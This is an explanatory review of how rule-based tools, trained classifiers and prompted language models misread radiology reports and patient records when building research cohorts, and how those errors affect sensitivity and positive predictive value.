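# Errors in automated extraction of findings from radiology reports and medical records for cohort selection

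## From free-text report to patient cohort: how extraction works

In medical research, extraction converts free text in a radiology report or patient record into a structured value, such as "pulmonary embolism: yes" (a pulmonary embolism is a blood clot lodged in an artery of the lung). The software that does this, called the extractor, can be a set of hand-written rules, a trained classifier or a large language model. Researchers filter patients by the extracted values to build a cohort, the set of patients who meet the criteria for a study, trial or dataset. Nobody rereads most of the reports, so a misread sentence can wrongly exclude or include a patient without anyone noticing.

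### What a report holds and what the codes leave out

The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* suggests a format for radiology reports. The report begins with identifying details, such as the patient's name and the type and date of the examination, followed by relevant clinical information (why the patient came and what doctors already know). The body describes the findings and compares them with earlier scans. The report ends with an impression, which gives a diagnosis if the radiologist can make one and a list of possible diagnoses if not.

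In *Automated chest X-ray disease screening using large language models*, Zhang, Vasudev and colleagues (2026) used 2,105 chest X-ray reports from one American hospital. Most were 50 to 200 words long, and some had sections missing. An extractor has to distinguish four kinds of finding in the report they print as an example: nodules that are clearly present, congestion that "may be" present, a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) that is absent, and rib deformities left by an old operation.

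The impression, or conclusion, of a radiology report reaches other records more often than the rest of the report. In *How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report?*, Kassab, Bailly and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,253 French physicians, of whom 17.4% read only the conclusion and 55.7% copied it word for word into the patient's record. Only 7.4% of invited physicians responded, so these percentages are rough. Still, a finding that the radiologist mentions only in the body of the report may never reach other doctors' notes.

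Hospitals also attach diagnosis codes to each visit, largely for billing. Searching these codes is much easier than reading prose, but it misses many cases. *Diagnostic accuracy of the international classification of disease "I26" code* (Kline, Wrenn and colleagues, 2025) checked the code for pulmonary embolism against 6,448 CT reports from American emergency departments. The reports showed 442 emboli. Codes recorded within a week identified 225 of them (50.9%), and codes recorded within a month, after billing staff had caught up, identified 254 (57.5%). Part of the gap comes from 43 patients who had only old clots, which the code does not really cover. Even if none of those patients were coded, the code identified only 64% of the rest. Of the 6,006 patients without an embolism, 31 had the code.

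The problem also occurs outside emergency care. *Undercounting diagnoses in Australian general practice* found no code for 26.4% of patients' diagnoses across six chronic diseases in 84 practices. Codes and reports also measure different things, because a doctor's diagnosis draws on much more than the X-ray (*Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification*). Some variables have no code at all. For example, researchers still copy the thickness of the carotid artery wall out of reports by hand (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026, *Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction*).

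### One report through the pipeline

Suppose a team wants to study adults with a new pulmonary embolism that did not follow a broken bone. The archive contains this invented report on a woman of 61:

> Clinical history: Fall three days ago, now short of breath. Pulmonary embolism in 2019.
>
> Findings: Filling defect in the right lower lobe pulmonary artery. Heart size normal.
>
> Impression: Acute pulmonary embolism, right lower lobe. No evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture.

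The team first selects documents, such as all reports of CT scans ordered to look for an embolism. This step can introduce errors before any extractor runs. Kline and colleagues discarded 553 of 7,000 reports because the scans were labeled as the right type but used no contrast dye. Selecting reports this way also misses patients whose clots were found on scans ordered for other reasons.

Next, the extractor turns each report into values. For this woman, the correct values are "new pulmonary embolism: yes" and "fracture: no". Software that ignores dates would count her 2019 embolism and return "yes" even if the new scan were clean. One way to prevent this error is to remove the patient's history from the text. When Kline and colleagues ran a rule-based program over full reports, they cut out the passages on past illness and on the reason for the scan. Another way is to process only the impression,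 but this loses anything the radiologist reported only in the findings section.

The patient may have several reports, so the team needs a rule for combining them into one value. Teams usually count a patient as positive if any report is positive. The team then applies the inclusion and exclusion criteria, which require an adult with a new embolism and no fracture. She meets them, so her data go into the analysis.

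If the extractor returns "fracture: yes", the patient is excluded from the cohort. Chen and colleagues describe a workflow meant to catch bad values, in which software checks each one for format and plausibility and sends failures and low-confidence cases to a human reviewer. But a wrong "fracture: yes" after a fall is correctly formatted and plausible, so no reviewer sees it unless the extractor also reports low confidence.

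### Three generations of extractor, one sentence

A patient's inclusion in the cohort can depend on a sentence such as "No evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" (a pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). A person immediately understands that "no" applies to both findings, but software has to determine that it covers the fracture as well as the pneumothorax.

The best-known early rule-based method is NegEx, which Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues built at the University of Pittsburgh and described in *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* (2001). It replaced a cruder filter in a system that helped researchers find patient reports for their studies. The old filter looked for six negating phrases and ruled out every disease mentioned between one of them and the end of the sentence. In "The chest X-ray showed no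 infiltrates and EKG revealed sinus tachycardia", it would wrongly rule out the tachycardia. NegEx uses 35 phrases, and a phrase such as "no evidence of" rules out a finding only if at most five words or terms stand between them. Some of the 35, such as "gram-negative" and "not ruled out", look like negations but aren't.

NegEx does not identify the 2019 embolism as historical. *ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) extended the method to identify conditions that are historical, hypothetical or someone else's, such as a parent's cancer.

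Later rules used grammar instead of counting words. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a labeler written to label 224,316 chest X-rays at Stanford. The labeler finds each mention of 14 observations in the report's impression, parses the sentence, and tests the mention against rules for uncertainty, then negation, then uncertainty again. The order matters because in "cannot exclude pneumothorax", a negation rule for "exclude" would wrongly mark the pneumothorax as absent if it ran before the uncertainty rule for "cannot exclude". A mention that matches no rule counts as positive.

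That default causes the error with the fracture. *CheXbert* (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes a real report with the words "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture", in which the CheXpert labeler marked the fracture as present because no negation rule matched the phrasing. The simpler five-word window would have caught the negation. Every rule set has gaps, which its developers find one at a time.

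Smit and colleagues built a trained classifier on BERT, a 2018 language model that represents each word using the words on both sides of it. They first trained a BERT model to imitate the CheXpert labeler's output on Stanford's reports. Although it was trained only on the output of the labeler's rules, this model marked the fracture as absent. It also handled the misspelling "cariomegaly" and the phrase "cannot be entirely excluded", both of which the rules had failed on. To produce the final version, CheXbert, they trained the model further on 1,000 reports that radiologists had labeled by hand.

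A classifier of this kind can only label the findings it was trained on. CheXbert has 14 outputs, none of them for embolism, so a team that wants to identify embolisms needs new labeled reports and another round of training. This approach was the mainstream until recently. For *A scoping review of large language model based approaches for information extraction*, Reichenpfader, Müller and Denecke searched the literature in August 2023 and found 34 studies, none of which used a GPT-style generative model.

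To use a **prompted language model**, the team writes its question in plain words, attaches the report and specifies the form of the answer. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Extraction of Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Features*, the model is told to answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the patient has an aneurysm, then to give its size in centimeters or "N/A". Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026), in *Who labels best?*, defined each field of an embolism report in the prompt, listed the permitted values, and enforced the field names and data types with a schema, a machine-readable template for the output. For the woman's report, the correct output would be "pulmonary embolism: yes; pneumothorax: no; fracture: no". The team can change the question by editing the prompt, without retraining the model.

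The schema guarantees only the form of the answer, so it would accept "Fracture: yes" just as well. The prompt also has to settle questions that a radiologist leaves open. Zhang and colleagues told their model to count "possible" and "cannot exclude" as disease and to ignore old abnormalities. Such choices can greatly change the size of a cohort. In the CheXpert training data, the rules marked pneumonia as present in 4,576 studies and as uncertain in 15,658, so counting the uncertain ones makes the pneumonia cohort more than four times as large.

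The two older generations are no longer the state of the art, but rules are still used in practice. *MultiCaRe-Thorax*, a chest X-ray dataset from October 2026, relies on a search for words like "no" in the 50 characters before a finding. In a test on 100 deliberately awkward sentences, the search got six wrong, each time because the "no" was too far before the finding. Fink and colleagues ran rules first and used a language model only for fields that the rules could not parse.

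### Counting the errors

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 reports, 2,000 truly have the finding, so the prevalence (the share of true cases) is 2%. The extractor has a sensitivity, or recall, of 90%, meaning it finds 90% of the true cases, and a specificity of 98%, meaning it marks 98% of the non-cases as negative.

| | Finding present | Finding absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor marks "yes" | 1,800 true positives | 1,960 false positives | 3,760 |
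| Extractor marks "no" | 200 false negatives | 96,040 true negatives | 96,240 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The positive predictive value (or precision) is the share of flagged reports that are true cases: 1,800 out of 3,760, or about 48%. More than half of this cohort does not have the disease. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

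With the same extractor, the positive predictive value rises to 92% at a prevalence of 20%, because there are fewer healthy patients to mislabel for each sick one. At 2% prevalence, perfect sensitivity would raise it only to about 51%, whereas a specificity of 99.8% would raise it to 90%.

Overall accuracy, the share of all reports that the extractor gets right, hides all of this. Here it is 97.8%, but a program that answered "no" for every report would score 98.0% without finding a single patient. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, ignores true negatives. Here it is 0.63, which reflects the extractor's errors much better. The two measures also differ in real data. The radiologists who labeled reports for Fink and colleagues reached 99.5% accuracy with an F1 score of 0.92.

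These figures are per report, but a cohort is made up of patients. If the rule is that any positive report makes a patient positive, a patient with five clean reports has five chances to be flagged by mistake. If errors were independent, the chance of being flagged at least once would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, instead of 2%. The same rule also helps find true cases, since a patient with two positive reports would have a 99% chance of being found. Both effects are usually weaker in practice because radiologists reuse phrases, so errors tend to repeat. But an extractor's specificity will still generally be lower for patients than for single reports.

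### Right about the text, wrong about the patient

All these measures need a reference standard, the labels that a test treats as correct. Fink and colleagues state that theirs is the report text, so an extractor is right if it returns what the radiologist wrote. Irvin and colleagues had radiologists look at the X-rays again for their test set. This standard is harder to meet because the original radiologist can also be wrong.

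*Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli*, a study of 1,534 heart CT scans, shows how a text extractor's sensitivity can differ when measured against the reports and against the images. The researchers confirmed 22 emboli on the images. The original reports mentioned 12, and the extractor found 10 of those. Its sensitivity was therefore 83% (10 of 12) against the reports and 45% (10 of 22) against the images. The 45% may be too high, because the researchers reread only the scans on which an image-analysis program and the extracted result disagreed, and so could have missed other emboli. Better extraction could not have recovered the ten emboli that the reports left out. Some omissions are deliberate. In *Analyzing Information Disparities across Modalities in Mortality Prediction*, a radiologist who compared 40 X-rays with their reports found effusions and emphysema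 that the reports did not name, many of them covered by the phrase "stable findings".

Pneumonia is a clinical diagnosis, as Irvin and colleagues acknowledge, so even the X-ray itself can only suggest it. Human labels also contain errors. In the embolism study by Kline and colleagues, trained staff marked 472 reports as positive, but 31 of those labels were wrong because a glitch in the online form changed "no" to "yes" when someone scrolled. The team found the errors only because it had run a rule-based program on the same reports.

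### Which error hurts which use

In observational research, false positives add people without the disease to the cohort and obscure what the study is trying to measure. Missed patients do less harm if the extractor misses them at random. The worst errors are differential, meaning that their rate differs between the groups being compared, for instance because one hospital's radiologists hedge more than another's. Differential error can create an apparent difference between groups where none exists, and a larger sample does not correct it.

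Trial recruitment reverses the priorities. Staff check each flagged candidate before enrollment, so a false positive takes them a few minutes to rule out. After a false negative, no one will look at the record again, and the patient loses the chance to take part. Similarly, a person reviewed the hits from the filter that NegEx replaced and threw out the mistakes, but could not see what the filter had missed.

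Imaging datasets use extracted values as labels for training or testing software that interprets the scans. *Large-Scale Multi-Cancer Detection by Learning Segmentation from Reports*, for example, describes a tumor detector trained on tumor counts, locations and sizes that a language model extracted from reports. When a finding is rare, false positives in the labels do the most damage. A flawless image model tested against the labels in the table above would agree with only 1,800 of the 3,760 positives, so its measured sensitivity would be 48%, the same as the extractor's positive predictive value. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of the same effect at 10% prevalence, where labels with 90% specificity made a perfect model appear to miss almost half of all cases. When nearly everyone has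 the finding, false negatives do the most damage, and they make the model's specificity look worse than it is.

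## Accuracy tests on single radiology reports

When a radiologist states a finding plainly, the best language models extract it from a single report about as well as trained people do. The models do worse when the radiologist hedges or compares the scan with an older one. Their scores also don't reliably predict cohort quality, because some studies publish only overall accuracy and others test on reports that are easier than those in a hospital's archive.

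### High accuracy, unknown sensitivity

*Cross-Institutional Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiology Diagnosis Extraction* (Moassefi, Houshmand and colleagues, 2025) is the widest test across hospitals. Six academic centers each collected 500 reports, 100 for each of five diagnoses: liver metastases (cancer that has spread to the liver), bleeding around the brain, pneumonia, fractures of the neck vertebrae, and growth of a glioma, a type of brain tumor. Every center ran the same script, which gave the same prompt to a language model on the center's own computers. Local researchers supplied the correct answers. One center compared eight models, and Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download, did best. Klenske reported in the bulletin of the Radiological Society of North America's 2025 meeting that the top accuracy at that center was about 95%. Pneumonia was harder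 to identify than the other diagnoses because radiologists describe it ambiguously.

The team scored the models by accuracy, not by sensitivity or specificity, so the results don't show whether the errors were misses or false alarms, which is the main question for cohort building. Suppose that half of 100 test reports have the finding and a model gets five wrong, for an accuracy of 95%. If all five errors are misses, its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 100%. If all five are false alarms, its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is 90%. In an archive where 2% of reports have the finding, the model that only misses cases would leave out a tenth of the patients with the finding but include nobody without it. The model that only raises false alarms would include every patient with the finding, but 83% of its cohort would not have it.

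Figures published by Passweg, Schwenke and colleagues (2026) in *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models* show that this happens with real models. The researchers gave five downloadable models 300 German-language reports on cancer patients at the University Hospital Basel and asked whether the cancer had spread to each of the organs relevant to the scan. The correct answer was "yes" for only 193 of the 2,634 questions (7%).

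In a test by Passweg and colleagues, human coders answered 98.4% of the questions correctly, OpenAI's gpt-oss:120b 97.6% and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B 95.7%. The researchers had decided in advance to accept any model that scored less than five percentage points below the human coders, and all five models passed. But a program that always answered "no" would have scored 92.7%, only 5.7 points below the human coders.

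The other published figures imply that gpt-oss:120b found about 75% of the metastases, while the human coders found about 91%. Llama 3.3 70B found about 93%, but 35% of the metastases it reported were not in the reports. Although gpt-oss:120b was the more accurate model, it would therefore have missed more than three times as many true cases as Llama. A team with staff to check every flagged patient would do better with Llama. The human scores may be a little too high, because any answer on which two coders agreed became the reference standard, even if both had misread the report.

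### Tests on easier reports

Fink and colleagues published sensitivity and positive predictive value for 2,923 reports of CT scans for pulmonary embolism. The reports came from 14 hospitals that share a radiology service and a template with 14 fields, such as whether there is an embolism, where it lies and how much of the artery tree it blocks. Hand-written rules reached an F1 score of 0.81 across all the fields. The best of 22 language models, Falcon3-10b and GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.98. A combined workflow, which applied the rules first and then used a language model for the remaining fields, had the highest score, 0.99.

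Eight radiologists who copied the fields from the reports by hand scored 0.92. They took about 33 hours in total, compared with one hour for the combined workflow.

These scores are higher than a team could expect on ordinary free text. Radiologists filled in a template that let them choose "suspicion" from a list when they were unsure, so the extractor seldom had to interpret hedged wording. The rules failed mainly where someone had edited the text after filling in the template. Fink and colleagues also excluded the 146 fields that the radiologist had left empty, so inventing a value for one of them did not lower a model's score.

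The reference standard also favors the combined workflow. Fink and colleagues accepted the rules' output as correct wherever it fitted the template and passed some consistency checks, and two radiologists reread only the 769 fields that failed. The combined workflow keeps the accepted output unchanged, so it automatically matched the reference standard on about 98% of the scored fields. Neither the language models working alone nor the eight radiologists had this advantage. An audit of 400 accepted fields found no rule errors, so the effect is probably small, but the difference between 0.98 and 0.99 is also small.

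The combined workflow's most common remaining error was that the language model picked a value for fields so ambiguous or contradictory that the two radiologists had left them unresolved. This matters for cohorts because the guess would look like any other value in a finished dataset.

Researchers can also make a test easier by how they choose the reports. Talati and colleagues at Stanford tested GPT-4 on critical findings, which are urgent enough for the radiologist to alert the patient's doctor. GPT-4 found 86.9% of them, and 90.1% of those it listed were correct, according to Imaging Technology News' *Report Shows GPT-4 Can Detect, Classify Critical Findings in Radiology Reports* (2025). For Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, the figures were 77.4% and 75.6%.

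However, the team drew its sample from reports that contained at least one of 210 listed terms. *Out of the Box LLMs Flag Critical Radiology Findings* states that this keyword search narrowed 440,537 reports to 2,543 distinct ones. A report that described an emergency in other words could not enter the test, so the sensitivity over a whole archive is probably lower than 87%. The team also excluded two of the 125 test reports because a content filter blocked them, which in a real cohort would leave two patients with missing values.

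A test set can also contain a far higher proportion of true cases than the archive does. *Extracting Pulmonary Embolism Diagnoses From Radiology Impressions Using GPT-4o* (Mahyoub, 2025) tested the model on 200 impressions from a New Jersey hospital system, half of which described an embolism. GPT-4o correctly flagged all 100 of those and wrongly flagged about five of the others, for a positive predictive value of 95%. But in a random sample of 1,000 impressions from the same hospitals, only 36 described an embolism. At that prevalence, the same error rates would give a positive predictive value of about 41%.

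A model that misses 3% of cases would still find all 100 in a set of 100 about one time in twenty, so a perfect score on 100 cases does not prove perfect sensitivity. Mahyoub also tested Clinical Longformer, a classifier trained on the 1,000 randomly sampled impressions. It found only 67% of the emboli, probably because 36 positive examples were too few to learn from.

### Revising the prompt

The same model's accuracy can vary widely with its instructions. *RAN SCORE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-14B, a downloadable model from Alibaba, on 300 chest X-ray reports from a Boston hospital. The model marked 21 findings as present or absent in each report, and the researchers compared its answers with the majority label from six chest radiologists. With the starting prompt, the F1 score averaged over the 21 findings was 0.753. Radiologists then reviewed the model's errors and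 revised the prompt by adding synonyms, clarifying vague terms and giving examples of sentences that did and did not count. After several rounds of revision, the score reached 0.956.

Accuracy rose only from 96.9% to 98.8%, because most of the improvement came from rare findings. The published figures imply that about seven of the reports described a pneumothorax, and that the model found two of them before the revision and all seven after it. Before the revision, its accuracy for pneumothorax was 98.3% even though it missed five of the seven. Sensitivity for fractures rose from 50% to 100%, but the set contained only about four fractures.

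Zhang, Lin and colleagues revised and tested the prompt on the same 300 reports, so it would probably score below 0.956 on new ones. They acknowledge both this and the exclusion of uncertain findings, which are among the hardest to extract.

A rule-based tool provides better evidence that this kind of revision works. *RADEX* (Howell, Zarei and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets doctors write search rules much as they would search a library database. The team wrote rules for thyroid ultrasound reports from five British hospitals, then repeatedly corrected them after looking at the errors on 200 reports. On 202 other reports, the corrections raised the F1 score by 0.22, to 0.94. The gain is about as large as the one for Qwen3-14B, but this one was measured on reports that the team had not used for tuning.

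Revising a prompt does not always improve accuracy. Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, tested how well models recognize findings that a report denies. They added short clarifications to each model's prompt about the patterns it missed most often. On about 80 reports, the F1 score of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus rose from 0.836 to 0.858, but that of Google's Gemma 4 fell from 0.878 to 0.858.

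Average accuracy can also stay steady while accuracy for single diagnoses changes a lot. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multi-Institutional Radiology Report Annotation*, an earlier conference abstract on the six-center project by Moassefi, Folio and colleagues, lists two runs of Llama 3.1 70B at Massachusetts General Hospital, one of them marked "simple". Average accuracy was 93% in the standard run and 91% in the simple one. But the simple run was far more accurate for one of the five diagnoses (97% instead of 82%) and far less accurate for another (66% instead of 97%). A team that needs a single diagnosis could therefore choose the wrong setup if it compared only the averages.

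A prompt developed for one model may also fail with another. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave their prompt to five models, GPT-3.5-turbo was right about an enlarged heart in only 48% of reports, while the other four were right in at least 96%.

The table lists sensitivity and positive predictive value, the two measures that matter most for a cohort. The sensitivities for Passweg and colleagues and the positive predictive value for Mahyoub are calculated from other figures in those studies.

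| Study | Test reports | Extractor | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moassefi and colleagues | 3,000, five diagnoses | Llama 3.1 70B | accuracy only | accuracy only |
| Fink and colleagues | 2,923 embolism templates | Rules | 83% | 78% |
| | | Falcon3-10b | 98% | 98% |
| | | GPT-4.1-mini | 96% | 99% |
| Passweg and colleagues | 300 on cancer patients, metastases | gpt-oss:120b | 91% | about 75% |
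| | | Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | about 93% |
| Talati and colleagues | 123, critical findings | GPT-4 | 90% | 87% |
| | | Mistral-7B | 76% | 77% |
| Mahyoub | 200 impressions, half with embolism | GPT-4o | 95% | 100% |
| Zhang, Lin and colleagues | 300 chest X-rays, 21 findings | Qwen3-14B, revised prompt | 95% | 96% |
| Howell and colleagues | 202 thyroid ultrasounds | RADEX rules | 92% | 97% |

### Wordings that cause errors

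Negation can cause both false positives and false negatives. An extractor that overlooks the "No" in "No evidence of aortic dissection" wrongly records a dissection. In "Tibial shaft fractures without displacement", "without" negates only the displacement, so an extractor that applies it to the whole phrase misses the fractures.

The newest models in these tests still make both errors, though not often. Weng and colleagues tested models on 1,200 English-language reports from three branches of a Taiwanese hospital. They showed each model ten worked examples, had it delete every passage reporting that a finding was absent, then checked which of 12 keywords, such as "fracture" and "tumor", remained. GPT-5.3 Chat reached an F1 score of 0.974, Gemma 4 reached 0.957, and Qwen3.6-Plus reached 0.950. Older, much smaller BERT-type classifiers scored slightly higher, up to 0.985, but only after training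 on 4,200 reports that a person had labeled.

Negations were harder to catch in shorthand than in full sentences. Gemma 4 caught 97% of those in full sentences but only 82% of those in shorthand such as "(–) Metastasis", so almost one in five shorthand negations would become a false positive. GPT-5.3 Chat caught 99% in full sentences and 97% in shorthand. Going by its scores, however, about 4% of the keywords it deleted belonged to findings that were present or suspected, and these would become false negatives.

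When a report hedges, the type of error depends on how the cohort is defined. If a report says "Right parietal lobe acute infarct cannot be excluded" (an infarct is tissue that has died for lack of blood), counting the patient is a false positive in a study of confirmed strokes, while leaving the patient out is a false negative in a study that also includes suspected strokes. In Mahyoub's study, GPT-4o flagged an impression that said the appearance of an artery "could represent pulmonary embolus", while the person labeling it had answered "no". Mahyoub considers such a flag useful because a doctor may want to look again, but it would still be an error when selecting a cohort of confirmed cases.

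Models also differ in how they handle the same hedged wording. In the Basel study, most errors concerned the lungs and lymph nodes, where radiologists often use ambiguous language. gpt-oss:120b mostly missed metastases there, while Llama 3.3 70B mostly reported metastases that the reference standard did not count. Switching models could therefore change the size of a cohort even with the same prompt.

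Vague descriptions of degree also cause errors. The RADEX rules counted phrases such as "thyroid gland appears slightly enlarged" as goiter, an enlarged thyroid, but the doctors who labeled the reports were stricter. The rules found every goiter in the test set, but almost half of the reports they flagged for goiter were false positives.

Old findings mostly cause false positives in studies of new disease. One impression in Mahyoub's study described defects that were "likely sequela of chronic pulmonary embolism" and reported no convincing signs of an acute one, but GPT-4o answered that the patient had an embolism. In *Out of the Box LLMs Flag Critical Radiology Findings*, the Stanford team asked its models to list known or expected critical findings separately from the others. Of the findings GPT-4 listed as known or expected, 81% were correctly classified in the main test set and 77% in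 a second set, compared with about a third in both sets for Mistral-7B.

The opposite error is to miss old findings when a study includes them. Qwen3-14B at first had trouble with fractures described in reports as healed, old or a "compression deformity", so it missed cases that the chest radiologists had counted.

Comparing a scan with an earlier one is harder still. In a test by Passweg and colleagues, 97% of the reports that human coders marked as showing cancer progression did show it, compared with 70% to 78% of those marked by the five models. A study that used these models to date when each patient's cancer progressed would record many progressions that had not happened.

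Text from the patient's history also tends to cause false positives. A report may begin "Clinical history: cough and fever, rule out pneumonia" and go on to describe clear lungs. The doctor who ordered the scan wrote those words before anyone had looked at it, but an extractor that ignores section headings may count pneumonia as a finding. Recommendations that follow the findings can cause a similar error. In "No CT evidence of acute infarct. Suggest MRI to exclude hyperacute infarct if indicated", the second mention of an infarct is only part of the advice to consider another scan.

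Removing the history prevents these errors but can cause false negatives when a fact appears nowhere else in the report. Howell and colleagues searched only the body of the report for most findings, but included the history when they looked for earlier thyroid surgery. Passweg and colleagues needed the history to identify each patient's original cancer.

Keyword rules produce false negatives when a report uses a synonym that isn't on their list. For example, "visceral pleural line with associated lung collapse" describes a pneumothorax without using the word, so a rule that searches for "pneumothorax" misses it. Howell and colleagues name missing keywords as a main cause of their false negatives. Language models recognize far more synonyms, but Qwen3-14B also missed such indirect descriptions until the radiologists added examples to the prompt. A team has to read reports that the extractor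 marked as negative in order to find missing synonyms.

Finally, the report may not mention the finding. Suppose it reads only "No change since the previous X-ray", and the previous report described fluid around the lung. The patient still has the fluid, but an extractor given only the new report will probably output "no". This is a false negative for the patient, even though it is correct for the text. Changing the prompt can't fix this error because the information is in another document.

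A missed abnormality can also cause a false positive if the team is looking for healthy people, for example as a comparison group. RADEX marks a thyroid as normal if the report mentions an examination and the rules find no abnormality, so a patient whose abnormality the rules miss can be classified as healthy. In the test, 15% of the reports that the rules marked as normal were not normal.

### From one hospital to another

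Radiologists at different hospitals write reports differently, so an extractor that works at one hospital may do worse at another. In the six-center project, Llama 3.1 70B performed fairly consistently. Moassefi and colleagues list average accuracies of 91% at the University of California, San Francisco, 93% at Massachusetts General, and 90% and 94% in two runs at the Mayo Clinic. Accuracy for single diagnoses varied more, ranging from 78% to 99% in San Francisco.

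An older model, Llama 3, varied much more between hospitals. Its average accuracy was 84% in San Francisco and 66% at Emory University in Atlanta. At Emory it was right in 90% of reports for one diagnosis and 41% for another. Some of these errors may not be misreadings, because the script accepted only short answers such as "Yes" or "No", and the team counted a long explanation as wrong even if its content was right. The team says this happened in a small percentage of cases, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

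Zhang, Lin and colleagues applied the prompt they had developed on the Boston reports, unchanged, to 150 Chinese-language reports from a group of hospitals in China. Qwen3-14B was at least 95% accurate for 16 of the 21 findings, compared with 17 in Boston, but its accuracy for pneumonia fell from 97% to 89%. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy for enlarged hearts fell from 48% to 15%.

In the Stanford study, GPT-4 missed a smaller share of cases on chest X-ray reports from another source than on the original mixed-scan reports, but a larger share of its positive results were false. Sensitivity rose from 87% to 98%, while positive predictive value fell from 90% to 83%. Testing only on the original reports would therefore have given a misleading estimate of both kinds of error on the new ones. The type of scan changed along with the source, so the hospital's writing style may not be the cause.

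Trained classifiers may lose more accuracy than prompted models on reports that differ from their training data. *Large scale evaluation of machine learning models* compared the two on the related task of identifying follow-up recommendations. The best trained classifier reached an F1 score of 0.979 on the impression section of reports similar to its training data. Prompted GPT-4 generalized best to new data, with F1 scores of 0.969 on chest X-ray reports from an outside source and 0.973 on CT reports from the researchers' own institution. The BERT-type classifiers that beat GPT-5.3 Chat on negation have not been tested this way. Weng and colleagues trained and tested them on reports from the same three hospital branches, and expect differences in reporting style to affect performance elsewhere.

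## Accuracy tests on whole patient records

Extractors do worse on whole patient records than on single reports, mainly because they miss facts and get dates wrong. They seldom invent a value. Their true error rate is hard to measure because clinicians who read the same record often disagree.

### What makes a whole record harder

A patient's record can contain hundreds of documents. Patients with inflammatory bowel disease at Mount Sinai in New York had a median of 269 notes each (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026, *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*). *Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG* (Çinar-Koraş, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 10,000 patients at University Medicine Essen in Germany. For the median patient, about a third of the documents were duplicates, and the software that converts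 scans to text rejected another 10% as unreadable. The date stored with a document matched the date in its text at most 59% of the time, so a program that sorts by stored date will often put events in the wrong order.

The documents also contradict each other. Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues worked for eight months with seven cancer research teams in California that used a language model to extract facts for their own studies (*"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, 2026). Twelve of the 14 extraction tasks ran into obstacles. One pathology report gave one cancer stage in its diagnosis section and another in the patient's history, and the researcher trusted only the first. Doctors copy text from old notes into new ones, so the latest note can contain outdated statements. They also retype parts of other doctors' reports, sometimes with mistakes, and give vague dates such as "six months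 ago".

Some facts can't be established from a single document. The first sign that a cancer has returned may be in a biopsy, a scan or a doctor's note, so finding the date of recurrence means comparing all three. The teams' tool processed notes piece by piece and could not make this comparison. Cancer progression, which the data company Flatiron Health extracts for research, poses the same problem.

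### How a search step can lose a patient

A long record may not fit into a language model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Many systems therefore use retrieval: they search the record and pass only the most relevant passages to the model. Klusty, Solie and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records*, describe such a system at the University of Kentucky. It works in four steps:

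1. An embedding model converts each report into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. A language model writes search terms for the variable, such as "stroke" and "cerebral infarction", and the embedding model converts these too.
3. The software calculates the cosine similarity between the search terms and each report, which runs from −1 to 1, and keeps the reports that reach a set threshold.
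4. The language model reads those reports and fills in the value.

Suppose that a man's stroke is recorded only in an invented physiotherapy note: "Left arm still weak since the clot was removed in spring." The note scores 0.36, below the threshold of 0.40, so the software drops it. The language model interprets the remaining reports correctly, finds no stroke, and returns "stroke: no". This false negative originates in step 3, before the model processes any of the record. A study of stroke survivors or a trial prescreening tool that used this method would leave the man out. Lowering the threshold would keep his note, but it would also pass more irrelevant text to the model for every other patient.

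When a system misses a finding and wrongly answers "no", a reader can detect the error only by reading the whole record, which is the work the system was meant to save. Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, argue that such omissions get too little attention for this reason. All eight clinicians they had interviewed so far worried about invented facts, but none had thought seriously about omitted ones until asked.

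A fact can also get lost after retrieval. If the selected reports are still too long, the software splits them into chunks, has the model read each separately, and merges the answers by a rule. In the Californian project, the model at first returned negative results for chunks that were irrelevant to the question. If the merging rule keeps the latest answer, a negative result from a recent irrelevant chunk can replace an earlier diagnosis. The researchers fixed this by telling the model to return nothing when a chunk held no evidence.

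### Searching or reading everything

Giving the model as much of the record as fits does not solve the problem. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 508 questions about Stanford patients who each had at least 100 notes. A language model drafted the reference answers from the notes, and physicians checked them. The researchers counted how many facts in each reference answer the tested model also mentioned.

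The best of nine models, Claude Opus 4.7, mentioned 78% of them when given the most recent notes that fit. Retrieval by similarity did about as well across models with 69% less text. Asked about one patient's history of pancreatitis, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the episodes of December 2020 and May 2022 but left out two admissions later in 2022.

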